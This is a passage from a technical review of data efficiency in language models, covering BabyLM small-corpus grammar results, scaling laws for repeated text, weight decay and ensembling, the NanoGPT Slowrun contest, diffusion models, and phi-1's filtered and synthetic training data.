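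Bazin and colleagues report that the models averaged 59% on BLiMP after 1 million words, 73% after 10 million and 80% after 100 million. At 100 million words they were 9 points below human accuracy, and training on 30 billion words closed 6 points of that gap. Almost all the improvement in agreement between neighbouring words came between 1 million and 10 million words. Accuracy on questions with words such as "who" and "what" improved more slowly, up to 100 million words. No model mastered the sentence pairs with quantifiers, such as "more than two" and "at least two" after "nobody".

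The commonsense result is less certain. It comes from a test with sentences such as "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", where the model has to work out what "it" refers to. The dataset is small and its results are noisy. But the result is supported by the part of LAMA closest to commonsense knowledge, where accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points between 1 billion and 30 billion words. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages, which the smaller corpora lacked, so some of its advantage may come from the kind of text rather than the amount.

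A result from T5, another type of model, conflicts with the SuperGLUE curve. Zhang and colleagues cite Raffel and colleagues, who found in 2020 that T5 models trained on about 500 million tokens of distinct text could perform about as well on such tasks as models trained on 34 billion. All the T5 models processed 34 billion tokens in total, counting repeats, whereas the small RoBERTa models stopped training once their validation results stopped improving. A 2020 draft by Zhang and colleagues suggests that, within limits, the amount of training may matter more than the number of different tokens. T5 was also about twice as large and used a different design, so the comparison suggests, at most, that some of the "billions of words" needed for language understanding could be repeated ones.

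### When models start to rely on grammar

A model can contain grammatical information and still not use it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built the MSGS test, on which ToddlerBERTa did poorly, to separate the two. They fine-tuned the same RoBERTa models to sort sentences into two groups, with training examples that fit two rules equally well. In one task, every sentence in the first group had its main verb in the "-ing" form and also had "the" before "a". The test sentences then set the rules against each other:

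- Training, first group: The girl is chasing a dog.
- Training, second group: A girl chased the dog.
- Test: A girl is chasing the dog.

A model that puts the test sentence in the first group has relied on grammar, and one that puts it in the second has relied on word order. Warstadt and colleagues score this from −1 to 1, while the ToddlerBERTa scores use a scale from −100 to 100. If the answers divide evenly between the two groups, a score of 0.10 means the model followed the grammatical rule for about 55% of the test sentences.

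Each of the 20 tasks paired one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. As a control, the researchers trained the models on each feature alone. Nearly all the models passed, although those trained on fewer than 100 million words did badly on two of the grammatical features. But when a grammatical rule and a surface rule both fitted the training examples, every model trained on up to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base often chose the grammatical rule, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time.

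The researchers then added a few training examples that fitted only the grammatical rule. The models trained on 1 billion words switched to that rule when these made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples. Models trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those trained on 1 million never switched completely. The preference for grammar therefore grows gradually with the size of the corpus, even though models start to rely on grammar without such examples only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

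The results also depend on the type of surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without helpful examples, but they relied heavily on capital letters. The threshold in billions of words is an average over these features, so it might change with a different set.

Later small-corpus models have hardly improved on this. Bazin and colleagues report that ELC-BERT scored −0.01 after training on 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million. Most other entries in the 2023 BabyLM Challenge had negative scores, and the organisers dropped the test afterwards.

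### Today's small models, ability by ability

GPT-BERT's BLiMP scores of 81.2% and 86.1% are close to human accuracy, though the model repeated its training data more than current rules allow. In a test where 20 people each judged 335 pairs, individuals agreed with the expected answers about 89% of the time. Their majority verdict was right for 96% of pairs, so the human standard could reasonably be set higher.

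More text doesn't guarantee a better BLiMP score. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the best entries of 2023 beat Llama 2 by a wide margin on "island" constructions, which limit where a question word can come from, even though Llama 2 is far larger and was trained on far more text. Llama 2 was stronger only on quantifiers.

The results are different for abilities other than grammar. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists scores for two models on the 2026 tests, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues give the range for ten leading entries on the September leaderboard. All of these models were trained on 10 million words.

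| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 baseline | Looped GPT-BERT | Ten leading entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLiMP, grammar | 50 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 67.1–73.1 |
| COMPS, properties of things | 50 | 51.8 | 51.0 | – |
| EWoK, basic world knowledge | 50 | 50.6 | 49.1 | – |
| GlobalPIQA, everyday physics | 37.5 | 35.1 | 34.7 | 36.1–40.7 |
| Entity Tracking, contents of boxes | 20 | 19.1 | 15.8 | 16.6–29.4 |

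GlobalPIQA tests knowledge of everyday physical actions and uses of objects. It has 103 questions with four answer choices and 100 with two, and the two sets count equally, so guessing scores 37.5 on average. With so few questions, a guesser's score would typically vary by about 3.3 points either way. The best of the ten entries scored 40.7, only 3.2 points above the guessing average, so the test gives no clear sign that any of them has learned everyday physics.

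The wrong answers may explain why some models score below 20 on Entity Tracking. According to Charpentier and colleagues, some of these answers repeat what a box used to contain, or what the neighbouring box contains. A model that favours phrases it has just read will pick them more often than random guessing would. The best entry scored 29.4, which is above chance but far too low to show reliable tracking.

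### Grammar that children rarely hear demonstrated

BLiMP covers core English grammar, most of which any corpus illustrates many times. The debate about innate grammar concerns rarer patterns. The best-known is how to turn a statement into a question when it contains two auxiliary verbs:

- Statement: The dog that can swim is barking.
- Correct question: Is the dog that can swim barking?
- Wrong question: Can the dog that swim is barking?

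The correct rule for turning an English statement into a yes/no question moves the main clause's auxiliary. A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, also works for short statements such as "The dog is barking", so most of what a child hears fits both. In a 2023 study, Yedetore and colleagues trained two networks on 9.6 million words of CHILDES, then taught them to form questions from examples that fitted both rules. On sentences where the rules gave different results, the transformer followed the correct one 26% of the time, according to Bazin and colleagues. The LSTM, an older type of network that reads word by word and carries forward a running summary, followed it 15% of the time.

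In 2024, Lan and colleagues tested the same two networks on more complicated questions. In "Which toy did Tom drop without breaking?", both "drop" and "breaking" lack an object, and the sentence becomes ungrammatical if only "drop" gets one, as in "Which toy did Tom drop the cup without breaking?" In "Which book did Ann buy and read?", "which book" must likewise be the object of both verbs. For the first type of question, the transformer chose the grammatical sentence in 31% of pairs and the LSTM did so in 49%. For the second type, the transformer chose it in 69% of pairs and the LSTM in 21%.

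Three of these four results are below chance, two of them by a wide margin, although Bazin and colleagues describe the results as hardly above chance. A network that scores 21% usually chooses the wrong sentence, perhaps because some other feature, such as a more common word sequence, makes that sentence more probable. The two networks also fail on different constructions, so the text alone can't explain the pattern.

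*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* introduces a broader test, PoSH-Bench, with 4,500 minimal pairs. It covers questions with two auxiliaries, islands, the choice of "himself" or "herself", and "wanna", which is possible in "When do you wanna sing?" but not in "Who do you wanna sing?" The table gives scores for GPT-2-type models trained on child-oriented corpora. These corpora are about three-quarters transcribed speech at sizes up to 50 million words, and mostly written text at 100 million. The last two columns give scores for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the four before it, and for the original GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

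| | 10 million | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million | 5-gram, 100 million | Original GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 55.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 57.5 | 78.7 |
| Islands | 67.9 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 63.9 | 95.1 |
| "Himself", "herself" | 53.4 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 43.4 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 64.9 | 61.5 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 73.6 | 43.6 |

Ten times as much text brought clear gains on islands and reflexive pronouns but none on questions. The researchers also trained models on corpora without the sentences that directly demonstrate the rules. These models still scored above chance on all four categories at 10 million words, which suggests that they can learn something from related sentences.

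Above-chance scores don't always show that a model has learned grammar, though, because a model can evidently pass many of these pairs by knowing which words tend to follow each other. On the same filtered 10-million-word corpus, the 5-gram model scored 60.7 on questions and the transformer 55.7, and both scored about 77 on "wanna". The results for islands and reflexive pronouns are better evidence of grammar, because the 5-gram model did much worse on them.

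Children do better than the models with less language input. In the experiments that *A Unified Assessment* cites, children's accuracy on questions rose from 38% in the younger group to 80% between about four and a half and six years old. Their accuracy on reflexive pronouns rose from 57.5% at age four to 89.4% at six. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with the models' scores, because the children produced or acted out sentences instead of choosing between two. But the models' accuracy on questions makes no similar jump at any corpus size up to 100 million words.

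### Do small models refute innate grammar?

Several researchers, including Steven Piantadosi in the 2023 chapter "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language", have argued that language models show there is no need to assume an innate grammar. Bazin and colleagues reply that the results with small corpora don't support this. A refutation would require a model that has no built-in grammar, is trained on no more language than a child hears, and learns syntax as well as a child does. Large models are trained on far more than that, and small ones fall short on the constructions in dispute.

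They add that the failures don't prove the opposite either. If a transformer can't learn question formation from 10 million words, the words may lack the necessary information, or the transformer may be bad at extracting it. Only a lack of information would support the claim that children must supply the missing knowledge themselves. BLiMP scores give some reason to suspect poor extraction, since GPT-BERT and the organisers' weakest 2024 baseline were 20 points apart although both trained on 10 million words.

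*A Unified Assessment* takes a middle position. It argues that innate grammar isn't the only conceivable route, because transformers can partly learn some of these patterns without built-in syntax, but that something further must explain how efficiently children learn. The researchers tried three ways to add what was missing, each with 10 million words. They first trained one model on strings of nested brackets to give it practice with hierarchical structure. They steered a second model's attention to follow each sentence's grammatical tree. For a third, they made distant words harder to use early in training, to imitate a child's short memory.

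The tree-based model did best on BLiMP and Zorro, but on PoSH-Bench no method helped consistently. Trees helped with questions and reflexive pronouns, while brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands. This is also a problem for a simple nativist account, because even a model that was given sentence structure didn't learn the way children do. But each idea was implemented in only one way, and another might work better.

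### Why facts take so much more text

Zhang and colleagues offer two reasons why agreement is easier to learn than long-distance questions. Agreement usually links nearby words, and many sentences contain several examples of it. Frequency explains even better why grammar takes less text to learn than facts.

Suppose a clear example of subject–verb agreement occurs once every 20 words, and a particular fact, such as a minor composer's birthplace, once every 100 million. (Both rates are invented.) If mentions of the fact are scattered at random, the chance that a corpus of N words contains at least one is 1 − e^(−N/100,000,000).

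| Corpus, in words | Examples of agreement | Expected mentions of the fact | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 500,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 million | 5 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 50 million | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 30 billion | 1.5 billion | 300 | virtually certain |

Suppose a fact appears about once in every 100 million words. A training set of 10 million words probably won't contain it, and no training method can recover information that isn't in the text. A set of 100 million words may contain one sentence stating the fact, which a model can read ten times under BabyLM's rules, but always in the same wording. If a model needed 100 separate mentions to recall the fact reliably, it would need about 10 billion words.

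Rules also generalise, while facts mostly don't. A model that sees half a million examples of agreement learns the same few patterns from all of them and can apply these to nouns it has hardly seen, but knowing where one composer was born doesn't help it learn where another was. Some facts are also far more common than others, so each increase in corpus size lets the model learn another group of them. This would explain why many of the LAMA results show no clear plateau.

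In a sample published by Charpentier and Samuel, GPT-BERT writes a fluent passage about Brazil that names "the Brazilian people" as one of the country's most famous indigenous groups. The sentence is grammatical and reads like an encyclopedia entry, but the model has supplied a plausible phrase instead of a fact.

The "wanna" results show that learning a pattern depends on how often it occurs in the training text, which varies with the kind of text as well as the amount. "Wanna" appears in only 0.011% of sentences in the Wikipedia corpus that *A Unified Assessment* used for comparison. The original GPT-2, which also learned mostly from written text, scored below chance on these pairs, while the model trained on 100 million words of child-oriented text scored 92.

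But frequency can't explain everything. Sentences that directly demonstrate the question rule make up about 0.2% of the child-oriented corpus. At ten words per sentence, that would be some 2,000 examples in 10 million words, far more than for a typical fact. Yet the models barely learned the rule, and removing those sentences did not consistently lower their scores. The rule is probably hard to learn because a simple competing rule fits nearly everything else the model reads. Warstadt and colleagues' models behaved similarly when they could use either a surface rule or a grammatical one.

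### Learning from examples in the prompt

Models of BabyLM size can't reliably learn a task from examples in the prompt, so the organisers kept fine-tuning in their 2025 tests. Charpentier and colleagues explain this by citing Olsson and colleagues (2022) on "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If "Zelda Quimby" has appeared once in a text, an induction head can raise the probability of "Quimby" the next time "Zelda" appears, even if the name is new to the model. The same mechanism helps a model continue a pattern of questions and answers. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

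The organisers' GPT-BERT baseline for 100 million words was trained on about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, which is below the range of 2.5 to 5 billion. The original GPT-BERT was trained on about 31 billion tokens, also counting repeats, which is above the range, although its corpus was smaller than 2.5 billion. Because the range refers to tokens processed during training, it doesn't show whether repeating a small corpus would be enough for the ability to appear.

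## How much can extra computing replace missing text?

Developers with too little text can use extra computing to repeat the text, train a larger model, or train several models and combine their predictions. This matters most where text is already scarce, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives good code, mathematics, medical text and languages other than English as examples. To find out how far computing can make up for missing text, researchers take a fixed sample of ordinary web text, without rewriting it or adding to it, and try to get the validation loss as low as they can with no limit on computing.

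### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for one pass over 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size for four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's validation loss was only 0.5% higher.

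They summarised their results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and R* is a fitted constant, 15.39. For four passes, R is 3 and e^(−3/15.39) is 0.823, so D′ = U + 15.39 × 0.177 × U, or 3.73U. Reading 100 million tokens four times is therefore worth about as much as reading 373 million different tokens once.

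| Passes | Worth, in copies of fresh text | Value of the last pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| unlimited | 16.4 | 0% |

The full law treats surplus parameters the same way, with a smaller constant of 5.31. Making a model too large for its text therefore stops helping sooner than repeating the text does, and Muennighoff and colleagues recommend using extra computing mainly for more passes over the text.

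The figure for 40 passes is much less reliable than the one for four. The formula assumes that further passes eventually stop helping but never do harm, though in practice they often do. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to 182 runs, leaving out most of those in which too many passes or parameters had raised the loss. They note that it badly underestimates the loss of some models trained for 44 passes. An alternative formula that allows for harm was fitted to 296 runs.

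The constant also varies considerably with the fitting method. When the same researchers assumed that repeated text loses value but surplus parameters do not, R* fell from 15.39 to 2.92. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted the full law to their own models, trained on the same web collection, and got 4.4. With these lower values, four passes over a text are still worth about as much as fresh text three times as long, but no number of passes is worth more than fresh text four to five and a half times as long.

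### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues first trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with the usual settings. A model with 300 million parameters improved at first, then got worse as it made more passes over the text. Larger models helped little, even with the number of passes tuned for each size. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss with these settings was 3.75.

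The main remedy was weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps increasing it. Patterns that occur throughout the corpus have this effect constantly, but a peculiarity of one document has it only once per pass, so weight decay tends to erase memorised details first. The usual value is 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that 0.8 worked best for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for those with 600 million and 1.4 billion. At the fastest point in training, a value of 3.2 shrinks each parameter of the largest model by about 0.3% per step, compared with 0.01% at the usual value.

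With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned together, larger models were always better. The results for four sizes fit the formula

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is in billions of parameters. For 300 million parameters, N^1.02 is 0.293 and the formula gives 0.17 + 3.43 = 3.60, close to the measured 3.57. For 1.4 billion it gives 3.47. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43, so almost all the benefit of size comes from the first billion or two parameters.

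### Why averaging several models helps

Kim and colleagues got below 3.43 by ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The models have the same design and are trained on the same text, but each starts from different random parameters and goes through the text in a different order. The invented example below shows the probability that each of two models gives to the correct word at two positions in a text, with the penalty in brackets.

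| | Model A | Model B | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First word | 40% (0.92) | 10% (2.30) | 25% (1.39) |
| Second word | 10% (2.30) | 40% (0.92) | 25% (1.39) |
| Mean penalty | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.39 |

The models are equally good, yet their average beats both. The penalty rises steeply as the probability of the correct word approaches zero, so avoiding a bad miss on one word is worth more than losing some confidence on another. The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. If A and B had given the same probabilities, averaging them would have changed nothing. (Kim and colleagues average the models' scores before converting them to probabilities, but the principle is the same.)

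Separately trained models may differ because text often contains several clues to the next word. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that a single model tends to learn only one clue when several would work, and that models with different random starting points learn different ones. An ensemble then uses more of the clues than any of its members.

Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each was enough to beat the limit for a single model of any size. The estimated limit for infinitely many such models was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when each model made more passes over the text with weaker weight decay. These changes make each model overfit more, which is worse for a model used alone. But some of the errors from overfitting differ between models, and averaging reduces them. The joint recipe increases both the number of models and their size.

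| Recipe, 200 million tokens | Loss | As uncertain as choosing among | Data efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard settings, best model | 3.75 | 43 tokens | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 31 tokens | 2.29 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | 28 tokens | – |
| The same, settings chosen for ensembles | 3.27 | 26 tokens | – |
| Unlimited number and size | 3.17 | 24 tokens | 5.17 |

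Only the first loss was measured on a trained model. Kim and colleagues extrapolated twice to get the last one, first to infinitely many models at each of four sizes and then to infinite size. The figures for models they did train are safer. Their best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe, and their best single model was 2.09 times as data-efficient.

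Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computing as running one of its members. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text without a prompt, then trained one new model of that size on the generated and original text together. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the new model's was 3.36, and that of the best single model trained only on the original text was 3.57, so the new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. As with Baby Llama, the models used as teachers were not trained on any outside text.

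More surprisingly, text generated by a single 300-million-parameter model could help train a better model of the same size, which reached a loss of about 3.43. The generated text contains no new facts, so the improvement must come from extracting more from the original text. One explanation is that the student, which starts from different random weights, combines what its teacher learned with what it learns itself, much like an ensemble of two models.

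The models with lower losses also did better on three question-answering tests, which Kim and colleagues ran only after choosing their recipes. Their best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average.

### 4 billion tokens of mathematics against 73 billion

Kim and colleagues then further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a finished model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical web text. They used 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion and compared the results with those from another team's settings. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

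| Training | Tokens available | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 24.3 |
| Other team's settings | 4 billion | 30.6 |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5 |
| Smaller batches, repeated passes | 4 billion | 35.8 |
| The same, eight models averaged | 4 billion | 40.6 |
| Other team's settings | 73 billion | 39.2 |

This is the source of the 17.5-fold gain, and it is weaker evidence about missing text than the experiments on 200 million tokens. Using smaller batches, so that the model processes less text between updates to its parameters, raised the score by almost 4 points with no extra text. The other team's settings were therefore not the best available, and nobody ran the full 73 billion tokens with the better ones. Strong weight decay didn't help here. The abstract of the version Kim and colleagues published in 2026 omits the 17.5-fold figure.

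### The NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026, the research company Q Labs (2026) opened the NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest on this problem. Entrants train on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages, and the lowest validation loss wins. One track allows up to 64 H100 data-centre graphics processors for a week, and others allow eight for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours.

The first entry, a single model with 2.7 billion parameters and a weight decay of 1.6, reached a loss of 3.402, which then counted as a 2.4-fold gain in data efficiency. By 19 March the record loss was 3.045, and Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain. The record entry averaged ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each. Halfway through training, the models began running ten of their 30 layers five times, a form of the looping that BabyLM entrants have also tried.

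The baseline for the tenfold figure is nanochat, an open program for training small GPT-type models. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lists the lowest loss among three sizes of nanochat model for each amount of text. This loss falls from 4.73 at 100 million tokens to 3.37 at 400 million, 3.05 at 1 billion and 2.89 at 2 billion. A loss of 3.045 on 100 million tokens therefore matches nanochat on about ten times as much text. By the same comparison, the opening entry's gain is 3.9-fold, so the original figure of 2.4 must have come from a different one.

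Q Labs says the first entry cost about $12, for 47 minutes on eight H100s. In the table, the costs of later records are calculated at the same rate, and each loss is read off nanochat's curve.

| Record | Time on eight H100s | Approximate cost | Loss | Data efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15-minute track, 24 April | 15 minutes | $4 | 3.332 | 4.4 |
| One-hour track, 26 April | 59 minutes | $15 | 3.195 | 6.1 |
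| Two-hour track, 4 May | 2 hours | $30 | 3.144 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited track, 19 March | 88 hours | $1,350 | 3.045 | 10 |
| Unlimited track, 23 April | 272 hours | $4,200 | 3.001 | 12.1 |

The first sixfold gain costs little, but doubling that gain costs nearly 300 times as much. These costs exclude failed attempts and the search for good settings. According to Q Labs, one hour on this hardware provides about 100 times the computing used in a single nanochat pass over the 100 million tokens, so the 19 March entry used some 8,800 times as much as a single pass. For a model of the same size, training on ten times as much fresh text would have taken only about ten times as much computing, so using fresh text requires far less computing where it is available.

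The baseline is also weak, at least for small amounts of text. Mandal and colleagues report that their own 1.8-billion-parameter model reached 3.802 after one ordinary pass over the 100 million tokens and 3.365 after four. On nanochat's curve, those results count as 2.3 and 4.0 times as data-efficient. Part of the headline figure therefore comes from using a better model and repeating the text a few times, before any ensembling.

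### How q0 reached 12.9

Training ten or twenty models from scratch is wasteful, because each has to learn basic English again. Mandal and colleagues' method, q0, gets many models out of a few long runs:

- The program makes large changes to the parameters at the start of a two-pass cycle and small ones at the end, then saves a copy of the model. The next cycle's large changes push the model towards a different solution, so the copies differ enough to be worth averaging.
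- After the first eight cycles, each new copy learns partly from the text and partly from the previous copy's predictions, so the copies improve over time.
- A short calculation on about 132,000 held-out tokens decides how much weight each copy gets. When it could keep only eight copies, it chose just two of the eight that were best on their own. The others corrected mistakes that the best copies shared.

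Eight separate models that made 32 passes each, 256 in total, reached a loss of 3.048. q0 matched that loss after about 56 passes and reached 3.003 with two runs totaling 256 passes. Without the second step, its loss was 3.028. Five longer runs, with 960 passes in total, lowered the loss to 2.987, which corresponds to 12.9 times nanochat's data efficiency.

The jump from 10 to 12.9 corresponds to a fall of only 0.06 in the loss, because nanochat's curve is nearly flat at this point. Scores on three question-answering tests rose from 64.4% for the separate models to 66.0% for the longest q0 training, but the standard error on each test is at least 1 point. Using the result also takes a lot of computing, because the best version at 256 passes averages the predictions of 128 copies for every token, though 16 do almost as well. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the copies into one model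 but have not tried it.

Similar methods have since worked on data other than text. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, report matching models trained on up to 56 times as much distinct data for molecules, and 24 times as much for DNA and crystal structures. Each multiple is measured against that field's established recipe, so the multiples aren't comparable with one another or with the figures for text.

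### Do diffusion models get more from repetition?

Masked diffusion, which won a BabyLM award in 2025, may also make repeated passes over a small text more useful. A causal model is trained on the same predictions in every pass, while a diffusion model has to fill new gaps each time, which should make the text harder to memorise.

Two papers from 2025, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* and one by Ni and colleagues, reported that diffusion models overtake causal ones when text is scarce and computing is plentiful. The first adapted Muennighoff and colleagues' law to compare how much each type of model gains from repeated text.

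Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that both papers used the standard weight decay of 0.1, at which causal models overfit badly. They repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with 257-million-parameter models.

| Weight decay | Causal model | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The original finding holds at the standard setting, but strong weight decay improves both models and removes diffusion's lead. The results were similar for models with 140 and 664 million parameters. The experiment shows that most of diffusion's reported advantage came from poor settings for the causal models. It doesn't show that causal models are better, for two reasons. The loss of a diffusion model is an upper bound, so its true value may be lower than 3.48. Xu and colleagues also tuned the weight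 decay for the causal model and reused that value for diffusion.

Masking random tokens still helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained causal models on each passage twice, once complete and once with some tokens masked, and had them predict the next token in both versions. In 1.4-billion-parameter models already trained with strong weight decay, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. The loss fell in all five matched pairs of runs. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, though each training step takes more computing.

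### Scaling laws that allow for harm

Several groups have tried to replace the 2023 law with one in which repetition can make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, then add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(total tokens read)^β + P × R × N/U.

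The first three terms are the law behind the Chinchilla rule: the lowest loss any model can reach, the loss added by having too few parameters, and the loss added by training on too little text. The last term is the penalty for repetition, which grows with the number of repeats, R, and the number of parameters per distinct token, N/U. If a model has as many parameters as the corpus has tokens and makes four passes (three repeats), the penalty is 3P. Doubling the model's size raises it to 6P, and so does making seven passes instead of four. This version fits the results better than the 2023 law. A more detailed version, in which each repeat raises the loss more than the last, fits better still.

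Lovelace and colleagues tested the laws by training the model that each one predicted would be best for 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing, 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

For half as much computing, the Chinchilla law gives a smaller model and eight passes. That model's perplexity was 19.0, so doubling the computing made the result worse.

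They advise training a larger model instead of repeating the text beyond a certain point, the opposite of what Muennighoff and colleagues recommend. But that point depends on weight decay, and raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) increase weight decay along with the model's size and the number of passes. Under those conditions, according to their law, a growing computing budget should go to larger models, more passes and more models in the ensemble.

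Xu and colleagues point out another problem with adding separate terms for model size and text, as the Chinchilla law does. Under that law, cutting the text from 400 to 100 million tokens raises the loss by the same amount for small and large models. In their experiments, the loss rose more for large models, even with strong weight decay. Their own law, SoftQ, lets model size and text interact, and it predicted results outside the fitted data better than the older laws did.

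Wu and colleagues instead changed the network. They used sparse training, which sets many or most of the possible connections to zero and keeps changing which ones are in use. Each pass over the text adjusts a somewhat different set of parameters, which may slow memorisation. With half the connections off, R* rose from 4.4 to 6.9, so a corpus repeated without limit could be worth at most 7.9 times its size in fresh text, up from 5.4. Turning off more connections brought little further benefit for a fixed corpus, though it reduced the computing needed.

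### The largest corpora tested

Most of these results come from very small corpora.

| Result | Largest corpus measured, in distinct tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Four passes nearly equal to fresh text (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 44 billion |
| Overfitting penalty (Lovelace and colleagues) | 6 billion |
| Further training on mathematics (Kim and colleagues) | 4 billion |
| Sparse training (Wu and colleagues) | 2.6 billion |
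| Strong weight decay and ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | 1.6 billion |
| SoftQ law (Xu and colleagues) | 400 million |
| Diffusion against causal models, both with strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 100 million |
| Slowrun and q0 | 100 million |

The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, over 300 times as much text as the largest corpus in the table and over 9,000 times as much as Kim and colleagues' largest. Vegesna and colleagues extend their law to 5 trillion tokens, where it gives an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters in total as the Chinchilla rule gives. Training that ensemble would take 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took.

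Kim and colleagues have a specific reason to expect their fivefold gain to last. They measured or estimated the best loss of each recipe at 200, 400, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve of the form A/D^α + E, where D is the number of distinct tokens. The curves for all three recipes had nearly the same α (0.23 to 0.24) and similar limits E (1.89 to 1.96). If α and E are in fact identical, the gain in data efficiency is the same for a corpus of any size:

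gain = (A of the standard recipe ÷ A of the new recipe)^(1/α).

With α at about 0.235, the exponent is about 4.3, so a 5% error in the ratio changes the gain by about 23%. The gain is also constant only if the limits E are exactly equal, and four corpus sizes are too few to establish whether they are.

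## Can better or rewritten text replace more text in large models?

The experiments on extra computing used a sample of web text without changing its wording. Developers can also change the text by discarding the worst of it, having a model rewrite it, or generating new text, as Eldan and Li did for TinyStories. Both were on the Microsoft team that next tried this on a more practical task, writing computer programs.

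### phi-1 and its 7 billion tokens

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short functions in the programming language Python. They argued that ordinary code is poor teaching material. Many files only make sense together with other files, and many just define constants or set up menus. A good textbook explains each idea fully, in a sensible proportion to the others, so they assembled three collections that came closer to one:

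- Filtered code, about 6 billion tokens. GPT-4 rated some 100,000 files for their value to a student learning to program. A small classifier learned to predict these ratings and picked the best files from a collection of over 35 billion tokens.
- Textbooks by GPT-3.5, less than 1 billion tokens. The prompts varied the topic and the intended reader, for the same reason that the TinyStories prompts contained random words.
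- Exercises by GPT-3.5, about 180 million tokens. Each of the 880,000 exercises describes a function and then gives the code for it.

The team trained the model on about eight passes over the code and textbooks, or 50 billion tokens in all, and then fine-tuned it on the exercises. HumanEval tests whether a model can write working code from descriptions of 164 functions. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of these problems. StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, solved 33.6%, or about 41% with a better prompt.

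| Training text | HumanEval, 350 million parameters | HumanEval, 1.3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered code | 12.2 | – |
| Filtered code | 17.7 | – |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1 | 29 |
| The same, then exercises | 45 | 50.6 |

In the smaller model, filtering and textbooks together added 8 points and the exercises added 25. The exercises make up less than 3% of the text and have the same format as HumanEval, so critics could argue that phi-1 was simply trained for that test.

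### Did the exercises contain the test?

Gunasekar and colleagues anticipated this charge. They first looked for runs of 13 words shared by the exercises and the test, and found four matches, all coincidental. This only rules out copying, so they then compared the meaning and structure of the code, removed every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem, and fine-tuned the model again. Even with 354,000 exercises (40%) removed, phi-1 scored 45.1%, ahead of StarCoder's 41.5%.

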